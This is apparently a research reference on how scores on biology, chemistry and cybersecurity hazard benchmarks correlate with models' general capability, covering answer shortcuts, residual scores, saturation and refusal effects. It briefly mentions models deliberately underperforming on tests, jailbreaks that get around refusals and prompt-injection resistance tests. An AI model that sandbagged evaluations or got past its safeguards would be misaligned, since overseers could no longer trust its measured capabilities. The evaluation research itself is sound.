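Multiple-choice options can give away the answer. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reports that the longest option is correct in 42% of WMDP's biology questions, so always choosing it would beat the 25% expected from random guessing, with no knowledge of biology. Options such as "All of the above" are also right most of the time. The researchers tested a small Google model, Gemma 2B, with the four options in all 24 possible orders, and it answered 172 questions correctly in every order. It still answered 39 of those correctly in every order after the question was deleted from the prompt.

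*Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering dangerous material out of training data, tested three larger models on the whole biology set, showing them only the answer options. Llama 3.3 70B scored 54.7%, Llama 4 Scout 51.4% and OLMo 2 32B 50.1%. Llama 3.3 is unlikely to have memorized the benchmark, because its reported training data end in December 2023, three months before WMDP came out. All three models got the same 405 questions right, 31.8% of the total. That number would have been only about 180 if their correct answers were unrelated, so the models seem to rely on the same clues.

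Not all of this is cheating, because a model can use real knowledge of the subject to work out the missing question from the options. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, distinguishes this from picking the odd one out. It asks models to guess the missing question and counts a shortcut only if the guess is wrong. *Deep Ignorance* did not apply that filter, so its count of 405 questions is probably too high.

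Shortcuts clearly inflate the level of a hazard score. If a model knows a share k of the answers and gets a share g of the others right by guessing, its score is

s = k + (1 − k) × g

If the model guesses at random when it doesn't know the answer (g = 0.25), a score of 62.5% means it knows half of the answers. If it can use the options to guess half of the others correctly, the same score means it knows only a quarter.

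Guessing inflates the correlation only if stronger models are also better guessers. If all models guess equally well, guessing raises every score without changing the ranking. The scores in *Deep Ignorance* for seven models of 4 to 8 billion parameters allow a small test of this. One column below shows accuracy on the 868 questions left after removing the 405. For the last column, the researchers took the options out of the prompt and checked which of the four answers the model gave the highest probability, adjusting for length. That version leaves out 197 questions that make no sense without options.

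| Model | All questions | Solvable from options | Remaining 868 | Options removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.4% | 89.1% | 64.6% | 46.3% |
| Tulu-3 8B | 69.6% | 87.2% | 61.4% | 49.8% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 67.3% | 86.7% | 58.3% | 42.9% |
| OLMo-2 7B Instruct | 66.4% | 87.7% | 56.5% | 45.4% |
| Gemma-3 4B Instruct | 63.9% | 85.7% | 53.7% | 38.1% |
| Gemma-3 4B | 61.0% | 79.5% | 52.4% | 36.2% |
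| The study's own unfiltered model | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% | 36.3% |

Every model scores 8 to 11 points lower on the 868 questions than on the full set, but the order of the seven models is the same. Scores fall much further when the answer options are removed, though the correlation with the original ranking is still 0.89. The models' scores span 21 points on the 868 questions and 16 points on the questions that models can solve from the options alone. If exam technique were producing the ranking, the spread should be wider on the latter. Seven models from four families are weak evidence, but they suggest that shortcuts distort WMDP biology scores much more than they distort the correlation between those scores and capability.

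*Deep Ignorance* also tested whether unfamiliarity with the multiple-choice format lowered models' scores. Training its unfiltered model on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents raised accuracy on the 868 questions by only two points.

Evidence on the cybersecurity questions is thinner. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) looked at questions on which an attack restored a model's accuracy after the researchers had tried to remove the knowledge. The longest option was correct for 11 of 21 such questions (52%) and for 1 of the 7 others (14%). Refusal or deliberate underperformance by a model would also distort scores, but by lowering them.

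### Holding compute constant

Training compute could be behind both scores. If more compute improves a model at everything, hazard scores and capability scores will rise together even if neither affects the other. A partial correlation measures how strongly two quantities still go together among models with the same value of a third. With H for the hazard score, C for capability and F for training compute, the formula is

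r(HC given F) = (r(HC) − r(HF) × r(CF)) / √((1 − r(HF)²)(1 − r(CF)²))

Ren and colleagues' paper gives two of the three inputs for chat models, r(HC) = 0.875 and r(HF) = 0.911. The result depends heavily on the third, the correlation between capability and compute, which the paper gives as a number for base models (0.965) but not for chat models.

| Capability–compute correlation | Hazard–capability correlation with compute held constant |
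|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.46 |
| 0.90 | 0.31 |
| 0.95 | 0.07 |
| 0.965 | −0.04 |

The samples also differ, since the 0.875 correlation comes from 26 models and the 0.911 from at most 21. With 21 models, even a partial correlation of 0.31 has a 95% interval from about −0.17 to 0.67. A proper check needs all three correlations from the same models, and Ren and colleagues' data would be enough to calculate them.

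If the missing correlation is 0.90 or higher, most of the 0.875 disappears once compute is held constant. At 0.85, slightly more than half remains. A large drop would suggest that hazard and capability are linked mainly because both grow with scale, which is close to the claim that hazard rises with scale by default, but it would not make the original figure false. It would also leave open whether a developer who improves a model without more compute, through better data or training methods, also raises its hazard score.

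In the reverse calculation, which holds capability constant, the correlation between compute and biology accuracy stays between 0.5 and 0.6 when capability and compute correlate at 0.90 or above. A plausible explanation is that WMDP biology rewards recall of facts, and that models trained with more compute remember more facts than their general ability would suggest. The same doubts about the samples apply to this result.

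Kearns ran a similar check on general benchmarks with a far larger sample. He used 19 kinds of task from BIG-Bench Hard, one of the 12 benchmarks in Ren and colleagues' composite. For each task he fitted a curve of accuracy against parameter count, then correlated the deviations from those curves. Adjusting for size this way lowered the mean correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48, so size accounted for a good part of the agreement but not all of it. Some of the remaining 0.48 may still be due to scale, because parameter count is a cruder measure than training compute and ignores how much text a model trained on.

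### The residual hazard score

A correlation describes a whole group of models. A developer with one new model needs to know whether its hazard score is unusually low for its general ability. To find out, an evaluator takes a reference group of ordinary models that does not include the new one and fits a line by regression:

predicted hazard score = a + b × capability score

The residual hazard score is the actual score minus the predicted one. A negative residual means the model scored lower on the hazard test than models of its ability usually do.

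The invented figures below show the calculation. The line that fits the five reference models best is 61 + 4 × capability.

| Reference model | Capability score | Hazard score | Predicted | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −4 | 45% | 45% | 0 |
| B | −2 | 52% | 53% | −1 |
| C | 0 | 63% | 61% | +2 |
| D | 2 | 68% | 69% | −1 |
| E | 4 | 77% | 77% | 0 |

Suppose two new models both score 60% on the hazard test. The first has a capability score of 0, so the line predicts 61% and its residual is −1. Its low score is about what a model of that ability gets. The second has a capability score of 3, so the line predicts 73% and its residual is −13, far outside the scatter of the reference models. Only the second seems to lack hazardous knowledge expected at its level of general ability.

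Real models scatter more than these. With a correlation of 0.875, the standard deviation of the residuals is √(1 − 0.875²), or 48%, of the standard deviation of the hazard scores. If hazard scores had a standard deviation of 12 points across models, a model would typically fall about 6 points from the line. A residual of −5 would then be unremarkable, while −13 would be worth investigating. So even with a high correlation, models of equal ability can differ quite a lot in their hazard scores.

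A straight line also fits badly near the ends of the scale, because accuracy cannot go much below 25% or above 100%. Kearns handles this by transforming accuracy before fitting. In its simplest form, the transformed score is

ln((accuracy − 0.25) / (1 − accuracy))

for questions with four options. A rise from 60% to 70% adds 0.54 on this scale, and a rise from 85% to 95% adds 1.25, which reflects how much harder the last few questions are to get right. The correction becomes important once the best models bunch together near the top of a test.

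A residual's meaning depends on the measure used to predict the score. A model that scores below what a general composite predicts (a negative residual) may be weak at all biology, for instance because its developer trained it mostly on code. Fitting a second line against a test of ordinary biology would separate that case from a specific lack of dangerous knowledge. Overlapping subject matter makes a correlation harder to interpret, but it is useful here.

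### One capability behind many benchmarks

Both the correlation and the residual rest on the assumption that a single number can sum up a model's general ability. Statisticians who study human intelligence face the same problem, and several researchers have recently applied their method, factor analysis, to language models. Researchers use it to find a few unobserved factors that would explain why test scores are correlated.

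Most of this work finds one dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on 10 widely used benchmarks and found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance. The paper treats this as a limitation of current testing, because it means many benchmarks measure the same thing. If so, WMDP would be another test that measures it.

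It is less clear what the factor represents. Krakauer distinguishes the statistical pattern of scores rising and falling together from the much stronger claim that one underlying ability causes it. A shared factor could equally come from shared training data or from models improving over time.

Kearns argues that the general factor is mostly a stand-in for scale. Scale is a large part of what the factor measures, but his results don't show that it measures only scale. In his data, one factor explained 72% of the variance the tasks shared, and it correlated with parameter count. When he added parameter count to the analysis and fitted curves instead of straight lines, he found three factors, with shares of 41%, 36% and 14%, instead of one dominant factor. But fitting curves without parameter count produced almost the same three factors, so the curves seem to have caused the change. Parameter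 count also explained less than half of the variation in the original factor. When Kearns predicted the strongest models' scores on a task he had left out, capabilities estimated from the other tasks gave much smaller errors than parameter count did.

Krakauer sees signs that a single factor explains less of the variation among recent models. On four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92% of the variance among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64% among four models released from September 2024 onwards, when models that reason at length before answering appeared. He acknowledges that four models are too few to establish this. The fall may also be partly due to a narrower range of scores, since models released close together differ less and the share stays above 90% when he analyses all the models together.

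He also removed the first component from his five benchmarks and found that 7 of the 10 correlations between the remainders were negative, with a mean of −0.24. He interprets this as specialisation hidden beneath the general factor. However, much of the negative correlation comes from the method itself. When five benchmarks contribute about equally to a component, removing it forces the remainders to add up to roughly zero, so their mean correlation must be near −0.25 whatever the models are like. The individual pairs are more informative. Competition mathematics and graduate-level science still correlated at 0.59, and arithmetic and programming at 0.53, so models of equal general ability seem to differ in which kinds of problem they handle best.

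This constraint doesn't apply to a hazard benchmark that isn't part of the composite, so a negative residual hazard score is not the same kind of artefact. The residual still depends on the mix of benchmarks in the composite. For example, a model that is strong in mathematics and average in biology will have a lower residual on WMDP biology if the composite contains more mathematics.

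## Repeating the measurement in biology and chemistry

The correlations so far come from open models released by mid-2024, all now obsolete. They also come from one kind of test, WMDP, whose questions all offer four answers and mostly ask for facts. The link between test scores and general capability could have weakened since then, because newer models differ from one another in new ways, above all in whether they reason at length before answering. Newer biology tests also cover practical laboratory knowledge, which general training may supply less reliably than textbook facts.

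### Tests of laboratory troubleshooting

*Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, Epoch AI, 2025) reviews how eight AI companies test their models for biological risk. The most common public tests were WMDP, the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) and LAB-Bench, a set of biology research tasks. Ho and Berg think many WMDP questions resemble a science quiz, possibly because its designers mainly wanted to help researchers develop unlearning methods. Ho and Berg consider VCT substantially more informative about real risk.

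VCT comes from the Center for AI Safety and SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats. Its questions describe problems with virology experiments and ask what went wrong or what to do next. Many include an image, and many depend on tacit knowledge, which people pick up by doing the work and rarely write down. The writers tried to write questions that a web search would not answer, and expert virologists with internet access average 22.1% on questions in their own specialities.

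The answer format also makes VCT harder than WMDP. Each question lists four to ten statements, and a model scores only if it selects all the correct ones and no others. Four statements allow 15 possible selections and ten allow 1,023, so random guessing scores between 0.1% and 7%, compared with 25% on WMDP. Ho and Berg point out that models do better on the same material when they pick one answer or write their own. A low VCT score is therefore partly a result of the format.

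The July 2026 release has 279 questions, but 172 of them need images, so developers often report only the 107 that are pure text. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the benchmark leaves out explicitly hazardous material, as WMDP does.

SecureBio has two other tests in the same format. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) has 200 questions on routine laboratory work and troubleshooting, with no focus on dangerous organisms. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) has 100 questions on laboratory work with viruses and other pathogens that biosecurity experts consider possible weapons. Comparing a model's scores on the two is a rough way to separate knowledge of dangerous pathogens from general laboratory competence. A fourth SecureBio test, World-Class Biology, has 96 questions with written answers, which other models grade against an expert's rubric.

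Two other tests use laboratory procedures with deliberate errors. In ProtocolQA, part of LAB-Bench, a model reads an altered version of a published procedure and a description of a disappointing result, then chooses the correction from a list. BioLP-Bench has 800 cases in which the model must describe, in its own words, the mistake that would ruin the experiment and ignore harmless changes. Ho and Berg doubt that invented errors resemble real ones, and note that an attacker could look up the correct published procedure. None of these tests measures manual skill, because doing so would require trials with people in a laboratory.

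### Comparisons between a few models

Measuring a correlation requires scores from many models on the same test under the same conditions. Ho and Berg found that such results are rare outside the public tests, because companies mostly run their private tests on their own models. Developers of open models do publish comparisons with other models, to show that a release adds little risk beyond that of models already available.

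Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) compares Code World Model, a model specialised in programming, with three other open models. The VCT scores cover 101 text-only questions.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP chemistry | MBCT | HPCT | VCT | BioLP-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.4% | 76.5% | 41.8% | 39.4% | 27.3% | 15.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 86.3% | 73.3% | 47.4% | 48.1% | 40.7% | 25.0% |
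| Qwen3-Coder | 83.2% | 65.9% | 38.5% | 33.2% | 25.7% | 12.5% |
| Code World Model | 78.1% | 64.6% | 32.7% | 31.2% | 23.8% | 17.7% |

Llama 4 Maverick and gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, are level on WMDP biology, but gpt-oss-120b leads by 6 to 13 points on the four practical tests. The gap on VCT alone is not conclusive because Meta's 95% intervals overlap (about 20% to 35% for Llama and 32% to 49% for gpt-oss-120b), but gpt-oss-120b also leads on the other three tests. It reasons at length before it answers and Llama 4 Maverick does not, which may explain why it is better at troubleshooting without knowing more facts. Alternatively, WMDP biology may be so easy that it cannot distinguish between two models this strong.

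Reflection, which developed Beam, compared 13 open models on SecureBio's tests and ran each test three times. Beam came first on HPCT with 61%, joint third on the text-only part of VCT with 52%, and eighth on both MBCT (48.5%) and World-Class Biology (37.9%). Its rank therefore depends heavily on which biology test is used.

Some of this movement is noise. A score of 61% on 100 questions has a standard error of about five points, and the top five models on HPCT were within one point of each other. Kimi K3, the leader on MBCT, beat Beam by 10.8 points on that test but trailed it by about 1.5 points on VCT. This could mean that Beam knows more virology than its general laboratory knowledge would predict, but it could well be chance, because a swing that large between two models is only about one and a half standard errors if the errors are independent.

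In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b further to make it as capable as possible in biology, so that they could estimate what a well-resourced attacker could achieve. The released version, without this extra training, scored zero on a set of written-answer questions about biological threats because it refused to answer. A test that requires written answers can therefore measure refusal instead of knowledge. This happens much less when the evaluator reads the probabilities the model gives to the four answer letters of a multiple-choice question.

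Wallace and colleagues also trained their model on the WMDP biology and chemistry questions and on BioLP-Bench, so neither benchmark could serve as an independent test of it. They relied on SecureBio's four tests instead. On average, the model did about as well as OpenAI's o3, a strong closed model of the time, and roughly three to five points better than the open model DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. Even after targeted training with expert data and a browser, it scored close to other strong models.

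### A new correlation from 21 runs

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, which Shanghai AI Laboratory published in July 2025, covers enough models to calculate a correlation. The laboratory tested 18 models, from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to o4-mini. It ran three of them both with and without a long reasoning phase before the answer ("thinking"), for a total of 21 runs.

All 21 runs have scores on 11 general benchmarks. Three test programming, two reasoning, two mathematics, one academic knowledge and one instruction following. The other two are agentic, meaning the model uses tools to work through a task in many steps. The laboratory also calculates an overall capability score for its biology charts, but half of that score comes from biology tests, so the way it is calculated would make it follow other biology scores closely.

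A run's general average here is the mean of its scores on only the 11 general benchmarks, each rescaled so that the worst run scores 0 and the best scores 1. The laboratory uses this formula for cases without subject tests. The correlations below are this reference's own calculations from the published scores. For ProtocolQA, for example, the squared rank differences add up to 226, so the correlation is 1 − (6 × 226) / (21 × 440), or 0.85.

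| Test | General average, all 21 runs | General average, 15 open-model runs | Parameter count, 15 open-model runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| WMDP chemistry | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| ChemBench toxicity and safety | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| BioLP-Bench | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| ProtocolQA | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.29 |

Dangerous-knowledge scores also track general capability in newer models and in practical tests. All five benchmarks have a correlation of at least 0.72 with general capability across the 21 runs, and the correlation is highest for the two based on laboratory procedures. Testing troubleshooting instead of facts did not make the hazard score more independent of general capability, and may have made it less so.

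The five correlations change only slightly under two changes to the method. Two of the general benchmarks, GPQA and MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), include biology and chemistry questions, and leaving them out lowers the correlations by less than 0.05. Counting each of the 18 models once, in thinking mode where it has one, raises them by 0.01 to 0.07. Sampling error is a bigger problem. The rough 95% interval is 0.41 to 0.88 for the correlation of 0.72 and 0.65 to 0.94 for the correlation of 0.85, so the gap between WMDP and the procedure tests could be due to chance. The runs are also related, since eight of the 21 are from the Qwen family.

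The 0.72 for WMDP biology is lower than the 0.875 that Ren and colleagues found, but the two figures are based on different measures of general capability. Their composite relied heavily on common sense and exam questions. The 2025 benchmarks give much more weight to programming, mathematics and multi-step tasks, which a model can improve at without learning more biology.

### Knowledge and reasoning come apart

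The last column of the table suggests why the tests behave differently. Among the 15 runs of open models, WMDP biology scores follow the number of parameters much more closely than the general average, while procedure test scores follow the general average more closely. For example, Llama 3.1 405B ranks 16th of 21 on general ability but 7th on WMDP biology, while the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, with thinking on, ranks 10th and 18th. The larger model apparently stores more facts, and the smaller one has had training that makes it much better at working through problems.

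Parameter count is an imperfect measure of size. DeepSeek's two models each have 685 billion parameters but use only 37 billion for any one token. Ranking them by the smaller number lowers the WMDP biology correlation from 0.87 to 0.75, still well above the 0.59 for general ability. Training compute would be a better measure, but the Shanghai scores don't include it.

The three models tested both with and without thinking allow a cleaner comparison, because turning thinking on doesn't change a model's parameters, and so doesn't change what it has memorised. The table shows how their scores changed with thinking on. The general average is on the scale from 0 to 1, and the other columns give the change in percentage points.

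| Model | General average | WMDP biology | WMDP chemistry | BioLP-Bench | ProtocolQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.49 → 0.64 | +1.6 | +7.1 | +3.1 | +23.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.60 → 0.76 | +0.5 | +6.9 | +3.5 | +16.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.68 → 0.85 | +0.8 | +3.0 | +2.3 | +10.2 |

Thinking raised the general average by about 0.16 in each model and ProtocolQA scores by 10 to 23 points, but barely changed WMDP biology scores. WMDP biology therefore seems to measure mostly stored knowledge, while ProtocolQA also measures how well a model applies that knowledge. WMDP chemistry falls between the two, possibly because more of its questions require a reasoning step than those in WMDP biology.

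This makes "general capability" less of a single thing than it was in 2024. Training a model to reason can now raise its general scores substantially while hardly changing its WMDP biology score. Its hazard score will then be lower than its general average predicts (a negative residual), although nobody has removed any dangerous knowledge from it. Evaluators can avoid this false signal by comparing models in the same mode or by predicting the hazard score from a knowledge test.

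Across the same 21 runs, refusal rates on SOSBench-Biology, a set of 600 prompts about misuse of biology, have a correlation of only 0.28 with the general average. Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest model overall, refused 74% of the prompts, while DeepSeek V3, the seventh strongest run, refused 13%. The high correlations for the knowledge tests are therefore not simply a result of which models were included.

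### When a test is used up

A correlation can also fall because a test has become too easy. Ho and Berg plotted scores on the public biology benchmarks over time, with much of the data from Justen (2025). In early 2023, models mostly scored below the human expert reference. Two years later, they scored clearly above it, and close to the maximum, on most tests. Ho and Berg conclude that nearly all of these tests are saturated.

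Evaluators call a test "saturated" either when models pass the experts' score or when they near the highest achievable score, and only the second affects the correlation. Anthropic's model card for Claude 4 called VCT saturated because the model had passed the experts' score. Ho and Berg think this was probably a mistake. The best VCT score at the time was o3's 43.8%, which could be near the ceiling only if more than half the questions were unanswerable or wrongly marked, and that is implausible. Models can score far above human level on a test that still separates them well. In the Beam comparison, the best text-only VCT score was 56.4%, which also leaves room for stronger models to score higher.

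Scores need room below the ceiling so that neighbouring models can differ by more than the noise. Suppose one model's true accuracy is two percentage points higher than another's. On 1,273 questions at around 87% accuracy, similar to WMDP biology, the weaker model will score higher about 7% of the time. This rises to about 24% on 408 questions at around 79%, similar to WMDP chemistry, and about 39% on 100 questions at around 61%, similar to HPCT. These figures treat the two models' errors as independent, which overstates the noise, since models tend to miss the same questions. As the best models approach a ceiling, the true gaps between them shrink, more pairs swap places by chance, and the rank correlation falls even if dangerous knowledge still grows with capability.

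A ceiling on WMDP scores would concentrate the disagreement with general ability among the strongest models. In the Shanghai data, 13 of the 21 runs score between 82% and 88% on WMDP biology, so some crowding has clearly begun. But the correlation with general ability shows the opposite pattern, at 0.72 among the 11 strongest runs and 0.55 among the ten weakest, though both groups are small. Most of the disagreement comes from large Llama models with more knowledge than their general averages suggest, and from a small Qwen model with less. In mid-2025, the difference between knowledge and reasoning seems to have lowered the WMDP correlation more than saturation did.

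The test may since have become too easy to separate the strongest models. The best score was 87.7% in the Shanghai runs, from o4-mini, and 86.4% in Meta's comparison, which used different models. If the strongest current models all score in the high eighties, a weak correlation among them would be little evidence that the test no longer tracks general ability. A harder test of the same subject would give better evidence. BioLP-Bench is hard enough for the 2025 models, whose scores range from 2.3% to 45.1% and have a 0.85 correlation with general ability. VCT could serve the same purpose for newer models if a single evaluator ran it on a few dozen of them.

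### Thinner evidence in chemistry

Most of the chemistry evidence comes from WMDP's 408 questions. Of the three most common tests Ho and Berg list, only WMDP covers chemical weapons. Meta's private tests all concern biology. Reflection's assessment of Beam's chemical-weapons risk also draws on a third-party evaluation, but WMDP is the only chemistry knowledge test it describes. Because the chemistry test is short, Meta's scores are less precise there, with intervals of plus or minus 4.2 to 4.6 points, compared with 1.8 to 2.3 in biology.

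ChemBench's toxicity and safety questions are the main alternative. All 675 are multiple choice, and scores in the Shanghai runs ranged from 30.0% to 47.7%, leaving plenty of room for improvement. Much of what the questions cover is knowledge that a laboratory safety officer needs, and they were not written around the steps of building a weapon. Scores on them have a correlation of 0.81 with general ability, which shows that chemistry knowledge rises with capability but does not show that dangerous chemistry knowledge does.

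None of these reports includes a chemistry counterpart to VCT that asks about real laboratory problems, so nobody can compare recall of facts with practical troubleshooting in chemistry, as was possible in biology.

Differences in procedure add to the uncertainty. In the Shanghai runs, the models wrote out their answers, and thinking raised their WMDP chemistry scores by three to seven points. Reflection took the most probable letter without letting the model reason. Its best score in 2026, 78.2% for GLM-5.3, is slightly below the 79.4% that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash reached in 2025. Progress could have stalled near a ceiling, or Reflection's procedure could give lower scores.

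The same limits apply to Beam's chemistry score of 62.4%. That is low for a model that came first on HPCT, and it could reflect a real gap in its chemistry knowledge. The published scores are not enough to tell, because they include only one short chemistry test and no practical one.

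## Repeating the measurement in cybersecurity

Cybersecurity allows a wider range of tests than biology or chemistry because a language model can run commands on a computer but cannot grow a virus. Evaluators can quiz a model about attacks and also let it attempt one inside a closed test environment. How closely hazard scores track general capability depends heavily on which kind of test they use, a difference already visible in the 2024 data.

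### Knowledge, habits and willingness

Ren and colleagues ran their models on WMDP's cybersecurity questions and on CybersecEval 2, a five-part suite from Meta. The table shows how each test score correlates with the capability score. As before, a higher test score means a safer model.

| Test | What it scores | Chat models | Base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP cybersecurity | wrong answers to knowledge questions | −86.0% | −88.4% |
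| CybersecEval 2, Instruct | safe code suggestions | −85.8% | −48.9% |
| CybersecEval 2, Exploit | detection of vulnerabilities | −50.3% | −37.5% |
| CybersecEval 2, FRR | accuracy on a test of false refusals | −24.9% | −44.2% |
| CybersecEval 2, Prompt injection | failed attempts to hijack the model | −18.6% | −16.8% |
| CybersecEval 2, MITRE | safe responses to requests for help with attacks | +40.4% | −19.6% |

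Only the Exploit part tests offensive skill. It measures how often a model detects vulnerabilities, the flaws in software that an attacker could use. The paper does not state whether Ren and colleagues inverted this rate, as they did with WMDP accuracy. They probably did, because otherwise the −50.3% correlation would mean that stronger chat models find fewer flaws, which is hard to believe. Ignoring the sign, the rough 95% interval for the correlation across 26 models is 0.13 to 0.75, compared with 0.70 to 0.94 for WMDP's cybersecurity questions. Capability was probably linked less closely to finding flaws than to cyber knowledge, though how much less is uncertain.

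The Instruct part has almost the same correlation with general capability as WMDP, but it does not measure hazard in the same sense. Stronger chat models were less likely to suggest safe code. One plausible reason is that they write more complete programs in the style of human code, including its insecure practices. An insecure suggestion endangers the developer who accepts it but gives an attacker no new ability.

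The MITRE part, named after an organisation that catalogues real attackers' techniques, measures willingness. Its correlation of +40.4% means that stronger chat models gave safe responses somewhat more often, although the interval runs from about 0.01 to 0.69. Among base models, which haven't been trained to refuse requests, the correlation is negative. The last two parts measure how well the model resists hidden instructions and how often it refuses harmless requests. In chat models, both correlations are below 40%, the level under which Ren and colleagues consider a correlation low.

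Other results from the same paper support the idea that refusal training weakens the link. Ren and colleagues used HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, and counted how often models failed to comply. For cybercrime requests, sent plainly or with one of three kinds of jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around refusals), the correlations with capability ran from −59.0% to −74.9% in base models but only from −19.5% to −33.0% in chat models. Base models are limited mainly by competence, so stronger ones comply with more requests. Once developers train models to refuse, a good part of the variation comes from how well that training worked.

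These low correlations do not show that offensive skill is independent of general capability, because they come mostly from measures of a model's willingness to comply. An attacker who gets around the refusals can still use all of the model's skill.

### Tests in which a model must act

Newer tests measure skill directly, and most take one of three forms. In a capture-the-flag task, evaluators hide a secret string in a deliberately vulnerable system, and the model must retrieve it. In an exploit-writing task, the model receives a description of a known flaw in real software and must exploit that flaw. In a simulated network, or cyber range, the model must carry out a sequence of steps against several machines, and some tests give partial credit for each step. These tests have no answer options that a model could take advantage of, and the evaluator can usually check success automatically.

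These tests have their own scoring problems, including how they treat repeated attempts. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) averages success over single attempts, while OpenAI counts a simulated network as passed if any of 16 attempts succeeds. A model that succeeds on one attempt in ten would score 10% under AISI's rule but have a 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%, chance of passing under OpenAI's. Scores from different developers are comparable only if they use the same rule.

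A test can also be too hard, which is the opposite of saturation. On CyScenarioBench, a set of end-to-end tasks from the security company Irregular, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 completed 16.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview completed 29.2%, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark scored zero. If most models score zero, the test cannot rank them, and the ties weaken a rank correlation even if the underlying skill closely follows general capability.

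Scores on tests of cyberattack skill also depend on how much of the task is already done when the model starts. In *CyberDualEval*, Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026) call WMDP "primarily a multiple-choice proxy for knowledge risk" and instead test what models can do. Their test has 430 tasks based on known vulnerabilities, each with three stages: explaining the flaw, demonstrating it, and turning it into a working attack. In one experiment, two open models attempted the last stage with and without a finished demonstration. On the 27 tasks where the demonstration was closest to a full attack, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash succeeded on 15 without it and 26 with it, while MiMo V2.6 Pro succeeded on 21 and 26. The six-task gap between the models disappeared when they were given the demonstration, so two tests of this kind can rank the same models differently only because one gives them more of the work.

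Refusals are the most serious problem in comparing such scores with general capability. Saebo and colleagues tested ten models and scored refusals separately from skill. Five of the seven closed models refused every request classed as risky and 28–62% of the safe ones. The three open models rarely refused and had the highest success rates, at 62–68% on safe requests and 59–64% on risky ones. On the risky requests, the five models that refused them all would score zero however skilled they were. A correlation based on those scores would mostly reflect which developers restrict their models, so a fair comparison needs versions with the safeguards switched off, which outside researchers seldom get.

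### The Cyber-ECI

No single action test covers enough models for a reliable correlation, but an index can combine several tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does this for general benchmarks, and Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) uses a modified version of it to build a Cyber-ECI from about fifteen cyber benchmarks.

Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains the method. Each model m has a capability C and each benchmark b has a difficulty D and a slope α. The predicted score is

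score(m, b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how quickly scores rise with capability. Epoch AI first refits the whole index with 34 cyber benchmarks added. The number exceeds fifteen probably because some of the suites have several parts. Epoch AI then holds the difficulties and slopes fixed and re-estimates each model's capability from its cyber results alone. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

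Suppose a cyber benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2, and a model with a general ECI of 150 scores 75% on it. Solving the formula for C gives 150 + ln(0.75 / 0.25) / 0.2, or about 155.5, so the model does as well on this test as an ordinary model 5.5 points more capable. The gap between a model's Cyber-ECI and its general ECI is therefore close to a residual hazard score, but measured in points of general capability instead of percentage points.

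Epoch AI scales every domain index to rise at the same pace as the general one, so the Cyber-ECI can reveal a single model that jumps ahead but not whether cyber skill as a whole is growing faster than other skills. The first fit also gives each model only one capability score for cyber and other benchmarks alike. If a model is unusually good at cyber tasks, part of that advantage will make the cyber benchmarks look easier than they are, which probably shrinks the gap that the second fit finds.

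The Cyber-ECI is best understood as an index of exploit writing, because that is what its benchmarks mostly test. Only one, from Microsoft, is explicitly about defence. None is a good measure of finding flaws, because the best models have already saturated every such benchmark Epoch AI knows of. Other evidence on finding flaws is hard to interpret. The number of serious vulnerabilities published by 21 large organisations was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May, just after Anthropic gave selected companies access to Claude Mythos Preview. But the companies also got up to $100 million in usage credits, and that much searching with older models might have found many of the same flaws. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program that other AI tools had already searched, got one minor vulnerability and four false alarms from Mythos Preview.

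### Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 against the trend

Epoch AI fitted a straight line to Cyber-ECI scores since early 2025 and measured how far ahead of that trend each new model was. Claude Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

The Mythos figure refers to the version that Anthropic gave its partners in April 2026. Some testers had used an earlier checkpoint, a saved stage of the training run, that performed very similarly to GPT-5.5, which partly explains the public disagreement over whether the two models were equal. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI found GPT-5.5 at a similar level to Mythos Preview. AISI's later tests of the April version gave a different result. Many of the benchmarks in the first comparisons were also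 close to saturated, so a better model could score only slightly higher.

The lead comes largely from two new exploit-writing benchmarks (ExploitBench and ExploitGym), AISI's simulated networks and Anthropic's own benchmark of flawed financial contracts. This helps explain the wide interval. Epoch AI calculates intervals for its domain indices by repeatedly resampling each model's benchmark results, so an estimate that rests on a few large jumps varies a lot between samples. The intervals for the two models overlap between 3 and 5 months, but Epoch AI still considers Mythos Preview much better than GPT-5.5 at writing exploits.

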